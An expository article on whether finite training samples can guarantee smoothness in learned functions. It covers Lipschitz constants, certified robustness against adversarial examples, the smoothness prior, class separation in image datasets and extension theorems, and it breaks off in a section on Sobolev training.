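# Whether finite training data can enforce smoothness in learned functions

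## What the question means

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from a finite list of labeled inputs and returns a rule that gives an output for every possible input, including those not on the list. For example, a spam filter trained on fifty thousand messages will classify any message. Engineers usually want such a rule to be smooth, meaning that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical outputs, but many trained systems are not. The question is whether the examples alone can guarantee smoothness, or whether it has to come from somewhere else.

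### Three points on a line

The training data is a finite sample of n labelled inputs, each with d coordinates. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. Training uses the sample to produce a learned function, which maps every possible input to an output. A function that matches every training label exactly is called an interpolating function.

Most of the difficulties already appear with n = 3 and d = 1. Take the inputs 0, 1 and 3 with the labels 0, 1 and 0. One function that interpolates these points joins them with straight segments, with slope 1 and then slope −1/2. Another is the parabola x(3 − x)/2. But a learned function need not interpolate. The least-squares line, y = 3/7 − x/14, misses all three labels, the middle one by more than 0.6. Whether that is a fault depends on where the labels came from. If they contain measurement error, a function that matches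 them exactly also fits the error.

### Steep, bent and rough

Continuity is the weakest thing one could ask for. A function is continuous at x if its output stays as close as one likes to f(x) for all inputs close enough to x, and the definition sets no limit on how close "close enough" may have to be. The Lipschitz constant supplies the limit. A function f is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x, x′,

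and the smallest L that works is its Lipschitz constant. On a graph, L is the steepest slope of any line that joins two points of the curve. The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864, in a study of Fourier series, according to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on neural networks with a known constant. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous and has no Lipschitz constant at all, because the line from (0,0) to (x, √x) has slope 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks.

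The definition covers all pairs of points, so the constant it gives is global. The local Lipschitz constant at a point uses only pairs near that point. The tent has global constant 1, set by its left side, but local constant 1/2 everywhere between 1 and 3. For a differentiable function on a convex region, the global constant equals the greatest length of the gradient, a standard lemma that Luo (2025) restates for networks in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the global constant arbitrarily large even when the function is nearly constant everywhere else.

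Higher-order smoothness concerns bending. A bound on the second derivative limits how fast the slope itself may change, and a function can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

| Function | Lipschitz constant | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Tent through the three points | 1 | none exists at x = 1 |
| Parabola x(3 − x)/2 on [0, 3] | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1000x | 1,000 | 0 |
| sin(1000x)/1000 | 1 | 1,000 |
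| tanh(1000x) | 1,000 | about 770,000 |

The tent is smoother than the parabola if we measure smoothness by slope, but less smooth if we measure it by curvature, because the tent's slope jumps from 1 to −1/2 at the peak. So "the smoothest function through these points" is undefined until we choose a measure of smoothness.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and tanh(1000x), in the last row, makes nearly the whole rise within a few thousandths of a unit around zero. It is still infinitely differentiable, which is what many mathematics textbooks mean by "smooth". Smoothness in that sense is a weak constraint, because on a bounded interval an infinitely differentiable function can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including its steep parts. In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) call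 smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term" and reject differentiability as a useful preference to build into a model, partly because it is a local property. They prefer the Lipschitz condition, which covers the whole input space and allows a choice of how to measure distance.

Having a finite Lipschitz constant is also a weak requirement. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has one, except networks with attention layers (central to language models), whose steepness grows with the size of the input. The important property is the constant's size, which depends on how distance is measured. If every coordinate of the 32-by-32 photograph shifts by 0.01, the change is 0.01 when measured by the largest shift in any coordinate, but about 0.55 in Euclidean distance, the usual choice.

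In optimisation theory, a "smooth" problem is usually one where the training loss, the number that training tries to make small, changes gently as the model's weights change. This has no direct bearing on smoothness in the input. Suppose we fit the model f(x) = wx, with its single weight w, to the three points by squared error. The loss is (w − 1)² + 9w², a parabola in w whose second derivative is 20 for every w. But the slope of the learned function in x is w, which could be a million. Brau and colleagues describe a case where smoothness in the weights is wanted, because a bound on the sensitivity to the weights helps to set how much noise a privacy-preserving training method must add. A theorem about one kind of smoothness does not establish the other, and papers do not always make clear in the title which kind they mean.

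### From slope to adversarial examples

Practical interest in steepness comes mostly from adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed very slightly to make the model's answer wrong. In image recognition, the change can be too small for a person to see. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) states the search for an adversarial example as a minimisation problem: find the shortest change δ to an input x such that some other class scores at least as high as the original class at x + δ, and x + δ is still a legal input (for an image, every pixel value stays between 0 and 1). This problem is generally intractable, so an attack finds some δ that works, which may not be the shortest. The length of that δ is an upper bound on the minimum.

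Slope gives a bound from the other side. A classifier's final answer is a label, and labels jump, so the map from inputs to labels is discontinuous unless it is constant, and cannot be Lipschitz. Underneath the label, however, there is ordinarily a continuous score. With two classes, the score f is a single number and its sign decides the class. Suppose f(x) = m with m > 0, and f has Lipschitz constant L. To change the class, an attacker must reach some x′ with f(x′) ≤ 0, so the score has to fall by at least m. The Lipschitz condition allows a fall of at most L · ‖x − x′‖. Hence

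‖x − x′‖ ≥ m/L,

and no change shorter than m/L can flip the sign. For a negative score the same argument works with |m|.

Lowering the tent by 1/2 gives a score of −1/2, +1/2 and −1/2 at the inputs 0, 1 and 3. At x = 1 the guaranteed radius is (1/2)/1 = 1/2. The score crosses zero at x = 1/2 and x = 2, so the nearer crossing is exactly 1/2 away and the guarantee is as large as possible. At x = 3 the formula again gives 1/2, but the nearest crossing is 1 away. The radius is too small because the formula uses the steeper slope on the far side of the peak. The local constant, 1/2, gives the correct radius of 1. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a local guarantee like this for differentiable scores, in which the bound on the slope need only hold inside a ball around x, provided the resulting radius does not extend outside the ball.

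With more than two classes, the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, replaces m. In Euclidean distance, the radius becomes the margin divided by √2 · L. This is the largest radius that the margin and L alone can guarantee, since *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) gives a function for which the guarantee is exact.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless one also knows how fast it can shrink. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one photograph. ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit. A network built to hold its Lipschitz constant at 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24. By the formula, its margin was only about 0.34, a thirtieth of ResNet-56's, yet it could tolerate a change more than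 three times as large.

The slope alone is equally uninformative. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz but leaves its decision boundary and its weakness to attack unchanged, because m and L shrink by the same factor. They also trained a network with constant 1 on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in a hundred classes, after replacing the true labels with random ones, and it reached 99.96% accuracy on the random labels. A bound on slope constrains a classifier only if something also fixes the scale of the scores, such as a requirement that they reach +1 and −1 at the training points.

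A guarantee of m/L also ensures only that the model's answer doesn't change within the ball, so a model that is wrong at x stays wrong throughout the ball.

A large Lipschitz constant L does not imply that adversarial examples exist. Take two training points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels, and the score tanh(1000x). The Lipschitz constant is 1,000, so at x = 1 the formula guarantees a radius of only 0.001, while the true distance to the boundary is 1. The function is steep only near the midpoint between the two points. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) uses a similar two-point case, with a jump at the separating plane, to show that a classifier may have no finite Lipschitz constant and yet be perfectly flat around its data. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as roughly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them, and such a function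 has a very large global constant.

A function can also be steep without coming near the decision boundary. The score 10 + sin(1000x) reaches slopes of 1,000 throughout its domain but never changes sign, so no perturbation can flip it. A small slope relative to the margin is therefore sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because steepness does harm only where it brings the score down to the boundary. A huge Lipschitz constant doesn't by itself imply that a network is easy to fool, although real image classifiers often are.

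### Four readings of "enforce"

The claim that a finite sample enforces smoothness could mean at least four things, and people who disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

The question may be whether the sample allows a smooth fit, which requires only one smooth function that matches the labels. The three points allow the tent, which has Lipschitz constant 1. No matching function has a lower constant, because the slope between the first two points is already 1. If two inputs with different labels lie very close together, the sample may rule out a smooth fit, since every function that matches both labels is steep between them.

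The question can also mean whether the sample excludes rough fits, which is a claim about every function that matches the labels. Even if a slowly varying function passes through all three points, so does one that rises to a thousand between them. Ruling out such functions by assumption would not settle everything. *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators* (2013) constructs a function that agrees with the observations and has the smallest Lipschitz constant consistent with them, but would still take many further observations to estimate well.

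A third question is whether training produces a smooth fit. Training selects one function from the candidates, and the data only partly determine which one. Luo lists the training data, the class of functions the model can represent, the learning algorithm and the parameters among the things that determine a network's constant. Training may therefore produce a smooth fit even though the data rule out none of the candidates, if the method happens to favour smooth functions. It may also fail to produce one when a smooth fit was available.

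Finally, the question may be whether anyone can check smoothness from samples. A function may be smooth even if finitely many of its values cannot establish that it is. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the slopes between all pairs of inputs, so the slope between any two sampled inputs gives a lower bound on the constant, but no number of sampled pairs gives an upper bound. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the same point about statistical estimation: unless every input has been sampled, one can build a lower confidence bound on the constant but cannot estimate an upper one. The lower bound does converge on the true value as samples accumulate, but *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) finds that, for any function, estimation from random evaluations gets harder as the number of coordinates grows. An auditor who can read the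 network's weights can get a true upper bound by multiplying the constants of the separate layers, though this bound is usually far too high to be useful. Béthune and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as networks grow.

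## The smoothness prior

Learning from a finite sample requires assuming something about the inputs outside it. The most common assumption is the smoothness prior, which people adopt before seeing any data. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, state it as the condition that x ≈ y generally implies f(x) ≈ f(y), where f is the function to be learned. They list it first among ten general assumptions about the world and note that most machine learning includes it. This condition is looser than a Lipschitz condition because it sets no limit on the slope, and the word "generally" allows exceptions without specifying how many or where.

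Learning methods have to make some assumption of this kind. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) base this claim on David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learning method does badly on some distribution of data. A method that works must therefore favour some functions over others. They observe that much of the statistical learning research of the preceding years had relied on smoothness alone.

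### How a learning method builds it in

The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the label of the closest training input. On the three points from the previous section (inputs 0, 1 and 3, labels 0, 1 and 0), it returns 0 up to x = 1/2, then 1 up to x = 2, then 0 again. The learned function is flat around each training point and jumps at the midpoints between them.

Kernel machines, a family that includes the support vector machine, produce something gentler. The learned function is a weighted sum of bumps, one for each training input:

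f(x) = b + α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

A common choice for the bump is the Gaussian kernel, K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/σ²), which equals 1 when u and v coincide and falls toward zero as they move apart. The user sets the width σ, and training sets the weights α. A single bump has a slope of at most about 0.86/σ, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most about 0.86/σ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

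We can fit the three points exactly this way, with b = 0. For σ = 1 the fit is a gentle hill whose steepest slope is about 1.26, not much more than the tent's 1. For σ = 0.1 it is a spike at x = 1 whose steepest slope is 8.6, and it is practically zero at x = 1/2. The labels are the same in both fits, so the difference in steepness comes entirely from σ. Bengio and LeCun point out that both extremes have drawbacks. With a very wide kernel, the boundary between two classes becomes almost flat and cannot follow a complicated target. With a narrow kernel it can, but the prediction at each point depends only on the few training points nearby.

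The prior also depends on how distance between inputs is measured. Bengio and LeCun point out that an image of a capital U shares more pixels with an O in the same position than with the same U moved a few pixels sideways, so the U's nearest neighbour in pixel distance may well be an O. Rosca and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a network which is too smooth under the wrong distance measure can ignore changes that matter to the task.

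Some target functions are not smooth in any useful sense. The parity function indicates whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, so an input's closest neighbours always have the opposite value. A short computer program can still compute parity, and Bengio and LeCun use the example to argue that smoothness deserves no special status among priors. They mainly object that a method relying on smoothness alone may need exponentially more examples as the number of interacting factors grows.

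### The target, its approximation and the learned function

A smoothness assumption can mean that the target function is smooth, that some smooth function closely approximates the target, or that training returns a smooth function. The first trivially implies the second, but otherwise none of the three guarantees another.

Bengio and LeCun defend the prior's successes by arguing that many functions of many variables "can be approximated well enough with a smooth function", so methods that use only the smoothness prior can give good results on them. The strength of this argument depends on how we measure the closeness of the approximation, as the example of a step function shows.

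Suppose the target on the interval from −1 to 1 is −1 to the left of zero and +1 from zero on. A continuous function can approximate it by replacing the jump with a straight ramp from −1 at x = −w to +1 at x = w. The ramp has slope 1/w, and its average error over the interval is w/2. With w = 0.01 the average error is 0.005, which most people would call an excellent fit, but the error next to the jump is still close to 1, however small w is. No continuous function can keep its error below 1 at every point, because it would have to be negative everywhere to the left of zero and already positive at zero. Limiting the slope also limits how small the average error can be. A function with Lipschitz constant L (for L of at least 1) rises by at most 2Lx between −x and x, where the target rises by 2, and integrating the shortfall gives an average error of at least 1/(2L).

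A smooth target and a tiny test error do not guarantee that the learned function is smooth, because test error is an average and smoothness must hold at every point. Suppose the target is zero everywhere and the learned function is also zero, except for one triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.001. The average error is 0.00025, and a test on randomly drawn inputs would land on the spike about once in two thousand draws, but the slope on the sides of the spike is 2,000.

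The ramp works better as a classifier than its worst error suggests, because only the sign of the score decides the class, and the ramp has the correct sign everywhere except at zero. If no input falls within a distance r of the jump, a ramp with w = r matches the step at every input that can occur, and its slope is only 1/r.

### How far apart image classes lie

In classification, a target function with two labels has to change label somewhere, so the smoothness prior cannot hold at every point, though it can hold around the inputs that occur. Bengio, Courville and Vincent list this as a separate prior called natural clustering. Under this prior, the classes occupy separate regions, and a straight line between examples of different classes generally passes through a region with few inputs.

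In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs in nine classes). For each image, they found the closest training image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They compared the smallest of these distances, the class separation, with the perturbation sizes that researchers usually allow an attacker. They also repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels.

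| Data set | Usual perturbation | Closest training pair with different labels | Closest test and training image with different labels | Closest training pair after random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

A robust classifier needs classes separated by more than twice the perturbation, since an attacker may perturb examples from either class. All four datasets meet this condition with their true labels. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of bad examples, including duplicate images with conflicting labels, which no function can fit. One house number in SVHN appears once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and three photographs in Restricted ImageNet appear once as a cat and once as a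 dog.

Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a smooth and robust classifier to exist. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart. Give each class i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and choose the class with the lowest score. The distance to a set changes by no more than the distance one moves, by the triangle inequality, so every score has Lipschitz constant at most 1/r. At an input from class y the score of y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r raises the score of y to less than 1 and leaves every other score above 1, and the answer stays the same. The classifier is therefore right on every input and remains right under every perturbation shorter than r. With two classes on a line, one to the left of −r and the other to the right of r, half the difference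 between the two scores is exactly the ramp x/r in the gap between them.

The "nearest member" in the formula is chosen from every input that could ever belong to the class, whereas a training sample holds only some of them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions and their measurements concern finite collections, so the two together do not prove that a perfect classifier exists for all such images. They add that if images from different classes do come close together, it happens too rarely to show up in the test sets.

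Their relabelling experiment is a reason for more caution. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the separation is still more than twice the usual perturbation when the labels are random, so a smooth and robust fit exists even for labels that no rule could predict on new images. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image is 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. When ten labels are assigned at random, about nine in ten images have a different label from any given image, so the second figure is close to the distance to the nearest image of any kind. Most of the measured separation therefore exists because the images are few and far apart in pixel space. Yang and colleagues emphasise that true labels give a larger minimum separation in every dataset, but these numbers are much stronger evidence that a smooth fit to a sample exists than that the target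 is smooth.

A new image needs to be close to training images of the right class as well as far from those of the wrong class. A test photograph of a dog may be 0.22 from the nearest training photograph of a cat and even farther from the nearest training photograph of a dog.

Neural networks can at least represent the robust fit. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave standard networks an unfair advantage by including the test images in training. The networks reached a robust accuracy (the share of images classified correctly even under attack) of 99.9% or more on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The results on CIFAR-10 were very different without the test images. To measure steepness, they searched around each test image for the largest ratio of output change to input change and averaged the results. A search can miss the steepest direction, so these values are underestimates.

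| Training method, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Measured steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Penalty on local curvature of the loss | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 |
| Penalty on the gradient of the loss | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |

Adversarial training fits the network to training images perturbed to raise the loss as much as possible. TRADES penalises the difference between the output at an image and the output at the nearby point where it differs most. On Restricted ImageNet the contrast was larger still, with about 32,200 for ordinary training and 201 for TRADES.

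Less steep networks were usually more robust, but not always. The gradient penalty made a network about as smooth as adversarial training did, but with half the robust accuracy. The gap between training and test accuracy seems to me the result most relevant to finite samples. Under attack, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly but only 43.5% of the test images, so most of its robustness did not extend to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES to 52.3% and lowered its steepness to 8. When added to adversarial training, dropout made the network slightly steeper and no more robust.

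### Whether continuity is the obstacle

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, accept that image classes are separated but argue that a continuous function may still be unable to match the best robust rule, however much data it learns from. They argue that each region of the input space may have a good continuous classifier, yet it may be impossible to join these into one continuous classifier for the whole space.

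Their theorem concerns decision boundaries in spaces with complex-valued coordinates, where each piece of the boundary is the set where some complex analytic function equals zero. According to the theorem, a continuous classifier with such a boundary exists exactly when a single analytic function describes the whole boundary. In domains with holes, there may be no such function.

The argument does not apply to the construction of Yang and colleagues. The construction's distance formula defines one continuous function on the whole space, whereas Barati and colleagues treat the construction as a set of local classifiers that still need joining. Holes do not affect the function's continuity, because the triangle inequality holds with or without them. Even for classes that touch, the distance to class B minus the distance to class A is a continuous score, positive inside A and negative inside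 B. The complex setting is also a poor model of the problem, because the zero set of a non-constant analytic function has two real dimensions fewer than the space around it. It therefore cannot cut a connected region in two, which a boundary between two classes must do.

The objection is partly right, because continuous scores cannot approximate a jump with a small error at every point, as the step function showed. But a classifier doesn't need that accuracy, since it uses only the sign of the score. Where two classes touch, a discontinuous rule is no more robust than a continuous one, because a tiny change in the input can cross the boundary either way.

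In their experiments, Barati and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary images, a second on adversarial examples and a third on both. On MNIST, the third reached 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 88.0% on adversarial ones, against 89.0% and 90.0% for the classifiers trained on only one type. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, it trailed them by 2.7 and 1.1 percentage points. In a further test with ordinary neural networks, switching between two specialised networks beat using a single network by a statistically significant margin. But two networks have more capacity than one, and a shortfall in one trained network is weak evidence about the best continuous function available. On CIFAR-10, their classifier reached only 25% accuracy, and they drew no conclusion from it. They concede that the question remains open without a proof, but for separated classes the distance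 formula already settles it in favour of continuous classifiers.

### Steepness next to the training points

Training may not find a smooth classifier even if one exists. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that it can fail badly even very close to the training images, where few people had expected trouble. The usual argument for deep networks was that they generalise to inputs far from the training data, such as the same object from another angle. Szegedy and colleagues noted that people who made this argument took for granted that a network correctly classifies images very close to a training image. They considered this smoothness a valid assumption about images, since an imperceptible change does not normally turn one object into another.

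They used a numerical optimiser to look for the shortest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. The optimiser balanced the length of the change against the network's loss on that label. It found a very close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. The networks included AlexNet, a large photograph classifier of the time, and a network trained on about ten million images from YouTube.

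The clearest figures come from a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. It classified all its training images correctly and misclassified 1.64% of the test set. Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change as the root mean square over the 784 pixels. Changes averaging 0.058 made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%.

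Geometry explains much of this difference. Noise of 0.1 per pixel has a Euclidean length of about 2.8, but it spreads over 784 independent directions and typically moves the image by only about 0.1 along any one of them. The chosen change has a length of about 1.6, all in one direction. Noise therefore barely tests the steepest direction, just as random test inputs seldom land on a narrow spike.

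Szegedy and colleagues described the networks as "fairly discontinuous", which here has to mean steep, because the networks are chains of continuous layers. For AlexNet, they computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of eight layers, from 2.75 for the first to 11 for the fifth. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, and a function with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot jump.

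A simple function can fail in the same way. A linear classifier, whose scores have the same slope everywhere, misclassified inputs after changes averaging 0.062, almost the same as for the network with two hidden layers. A much heavier penalty on its weights raised this average to 0.14 but also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

Images altered to fool one network can also fool a network trained on different data, which suggests that the errors don't come only from accidents of a particular sample. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two disjoint halves and trained networks on each. They then altered test images to fool a network trained on the first half and gave them to a network of the same design trained on the second. The second network's error rate was 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size, which is a weak effect. When they increased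 the size of the changes to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. A network of a different design, trained on the first half, had an error rate of 98% on the images with the larger changes.

So the direction of the change carries over between samples better than its exact length does. This is evidence against the weak spots being specific to one set of images. Gaps in the data could still be the cause, because two samples from the same source can leave the same regions empty.

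Putting adversarial examples back into the training data slightly improved ordinary accuracy. A two-layer MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% for carefully tuned dropout. Accuracy improved only when the training data also included adversarial examples generated for the outputs of the inner layers.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested an explanation for how networks can do well on test images and still make errors close to almost every input. Adversarial examples might be extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers on the number line. The comparison cannot be exact for a continuous network. If a wrong class scores strictly higher at some point, it also scores higher throughout a small ball around that point, whereas every interval around a rational number contains irrational numbers. The paper's results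 also suggest that the wrong regions have some depth, because the changes lengthened to 0.1 still always fooled the networks they were made for.

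## What a finite sample fixes and what it leaves open

The networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested could match every training label and still be steep right beside the training images. To find out whether better data could have prevented this, we can assume that every label is correct and consider all the functions that match the labels, regardless of how training might find them. The sample determines how smooth the smoothest of these functions is, but it doesn't limit how rough the others can be.

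### The steepest slope in the sample

The slope between any two training points is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of every interpolating function. The best such bound is the largest slope over all pairs:

L₀ = max |yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0) give L₀ = 1.

If the labels are exact, the target function also matches them, so they never force a fit to be steeper than the target. L₀ therefore never exceeds the target's own constant. More points can raise L₀, but only up to that limit.

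In classification, L₀ depends on the class separation. Suppose a score must equal +1 on one class and −1 on all others. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 then imply that L₀ is at most 2/0.212, or about 9.4, with the true labels and at most 16 with random labels.

### Fits that attain the bound

A fit with constant exactly L₀ always exists when the output is a single number. The construction goes back to work that the mathematicians Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney published in 1934. Choose any L of at least L₀ and define

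U(x) = min over i of (yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖),

V(x) = max over i of (yᵢ − L‖x − xᵢ‖).

Each term of U is a cone that opens upward from a training point, and U equals the lowest cone at x. The terms of V are cones that open downward, and V equals the highest cone at x.

Both functions match the labels. At a training input xⱼ, the cone that starts there has the value yⱼ. Any other cone of U has the value yᵢ + L‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖, which is at least yⱼ because no two labels differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. So U(xⱼ) = yⱼ. The slope of U is also at most L. Suppose cone i is the lowest at x′. By the triangle inequality, that cone rises by at most L‖x − x′‖ between x′ and x. Since U(x) is no higher than the cone, U(x) ≤ U(x′) + L‖x − x′‖. Swapping x and x′ gives the other half of the Lipschitz condition. The same argument works for V with the signs reversed.

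All other fits with constant at most L lie between V and U. Such a function passes through each (xᵢ, yᵢ) and can change by at most L‖x − xᵢ‖ between xᵢ and x, so it stays below every cone of U and above every cone of V. As Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) note in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, any weighted average of U and V is also a fit with constant at most L. The possible values at x therefore fill the interval from V(x) to U(x). The formulas need only a distance between inputs. Sanjuan and colleagues apply them to pig farms, where an input is a farm's recent monthly record of climate and production and the output is its next farrowing rate, the share of mated sows that give birth.

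The three points show how much depends on L. The input x = 2 is at distance 2 from the first training input and at distance 1 from the other two. With L = 1,

U(2) = min(0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 1) = 1 and V(2) = max(0 − 2, 1 − 1, 0 − 1) = 0.

| Assumed bound L | Possible values at x = 2 | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | none, since no fit exists | – |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 to 2 | 3 |
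| 10 | −9 to 10 | 19 |
| No bound | every real number | unlimited |

For every L ≥ 1, the interval runs from 1 − L to L. At x = 1/2, however, assuming L = 1 leaves only the value 1/2, because a function with that bound must rise at the maximum slope all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

The interval is at most 2Lr wide, where r is the distance from x to the nearest training input. If that input has the label y, its two cones give U(x) ≤ y + Lr and V(x) ≥ y − Lr, and these limits are 2Lr apart. At x = 2, where r = 1, the other training points narrow the interval slightly. Beyond the last training point, they may not narrow it. At x = 10, with L = 1, the possible values run from −7 to 7, a full width of 2Lr. The covering radius of a region is the largest distance from any of its points to the nearest training input, so the interval is at most 2L times the covering radius wide anywhere in the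 region.

If we know L and want a single prediction, the midpoint of the interval has the smallest worst-case error, which is at most Lr. U and V could each be the target, and any guess is at least half the interval's width away from one of them. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, and *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (2026), which describes the LipFit software package, both present the midpoint fit as optimal in this sense. It can still be steeper than other fits to the same data. For the three points with L = 1, the midpoint fit stays at 1 until x = 1.5, falls to 0 at x = 2.5 with slope −1, and then stays at 0, so its middle stretch is twice as steep as the tent there.

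When the output is a list of numbers, such as ten class scores, we can extend each coordinate separately. The appendix of *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) notes that this multiplies the constant by a factor that depends only on the number of outputs. With Euclidean distance, the factor is at most the square root of that number, or about 3.2 for ten scores. But Mojżesz Kirszbraun proved in 1934 that some extension keeps the constant unchanged if both inputs and outputs use Euclidean distance.

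Kirszbraun's theorem can fail when the distance between inputs is the largest change in any coordinate, which is the distance Yang and colleagues used. Under this distance, the points (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1) are all 2 apart. If they map to the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, the constant on these points is 1. The origin is at distance 1 from all three points, so an extension with constant 1 would have to send it to a point within 1 of every corner. No such point exists, because even the centre of the triangle is about 1.15 from each corner. For vector outputs, the steepest slope in the sample may therefore be somewhat smaller than the smallest constant that a fit can achieve.

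### Why the sample gives no upper bound

Between any two training points there is room for a bump. A standard one, with height A, centre c and half-width w, is

b(x) = A · exp(1 − 1/(1 − t²)), where t = (x − c)/w,

for t between −1 and 1, and b(x) = 0 everywhere else. It is infinitely differentiable, including at its edges, and its steepest slope is about 2.17 · A/w. If the bump's support (the interval where it isn't zero) contains no training input, adding it to a fit leaves every label matched.

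The parabola x(3 − x)/2 fits the three points. Adding a bump at x = 2 with A = 1,000 and w = 0.5 gives an infinitely differentiable function that still matches the labels exactly, but it equals 1,001 at x = 2 and its slope reaches about 4,340. A low bump can be even steeper if it is narrow. With A = 0.01 and w = 0.000001, no output changes by more than 0.01, but the slope reaches about 21,700.

Bumps can also create adversarial examples as close to a training point as we like. If we lower the tent by 1/2, the score at the training point x = 1 is +1/2. Subtracting a bump of height 1 and half-width 0.0005 centered at x = 1.001 leaves that score unchanged but makes the score at x = 1.001 about −1/2, so even perfect labels at the three training points don't rule out adversarial examples.

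The sample doesn't limit average steepness either. *Functions with average smoothness* replaces the worst-case constant with an average, so that a steep but rarely visited region contributes little. But the bump rises by A and falls by A, so its average steepness over the interval from 0 to 3 is 2A/3 however narrow it is, and the sample doesn't limit A.

Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) prove in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* that networks can form such bumps even when the size of their weights is limited. They studied networks with a fixed number of layers, built from the function max(0, x), known as ReLU. They build a bump out of such a network and count the places where it could be. If there are enough places, at least half of them contain no sample, and a learner that sees only zeros can't tell the zero function from a bump in one of these places.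 Choosing each new sampling point after seeing the earlier labels doesn't avoid the problem.

Limiting the weights also limits the slope, so bumps in these networks can't be arbitrarily tall for their width. With enough samples, a learner can therefore get every output nearly right, but the number needed can be enormous. For 15 input coordinates, 7 layers of width 45 and weights of at most 2, Berner and colleagues calculate that getting the error below 1/1,024 at every point would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. A small average error requires far fewer samples, because a narrow bump adds little to the average.

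This is a worst-case result, and it leaves open how typical the worst case is. The paper's experiments show a milder version of the effect. One network, trained on 1,000 points from a wavy function of one variable, had an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19. In another experiment, the target was a small network with narrow spikes between the 100 samples. The trained network passed smoothly over the spikes, so the learned function was smoother than the target. Samples cannot reveal a spike that falls between them, whether it is in the learned function or the target.

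### Adding derivatives to the data

Labels are values, and one might think that the trouble comes from not knowing the slopes. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, supply the slopes too. Besides the usual penalty for wrong values, their training objective has a penalty for wrong derivatives at the training inputs:

sum over i of [ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + ‖∇f(xᵢ) − gᵢ‖² ],

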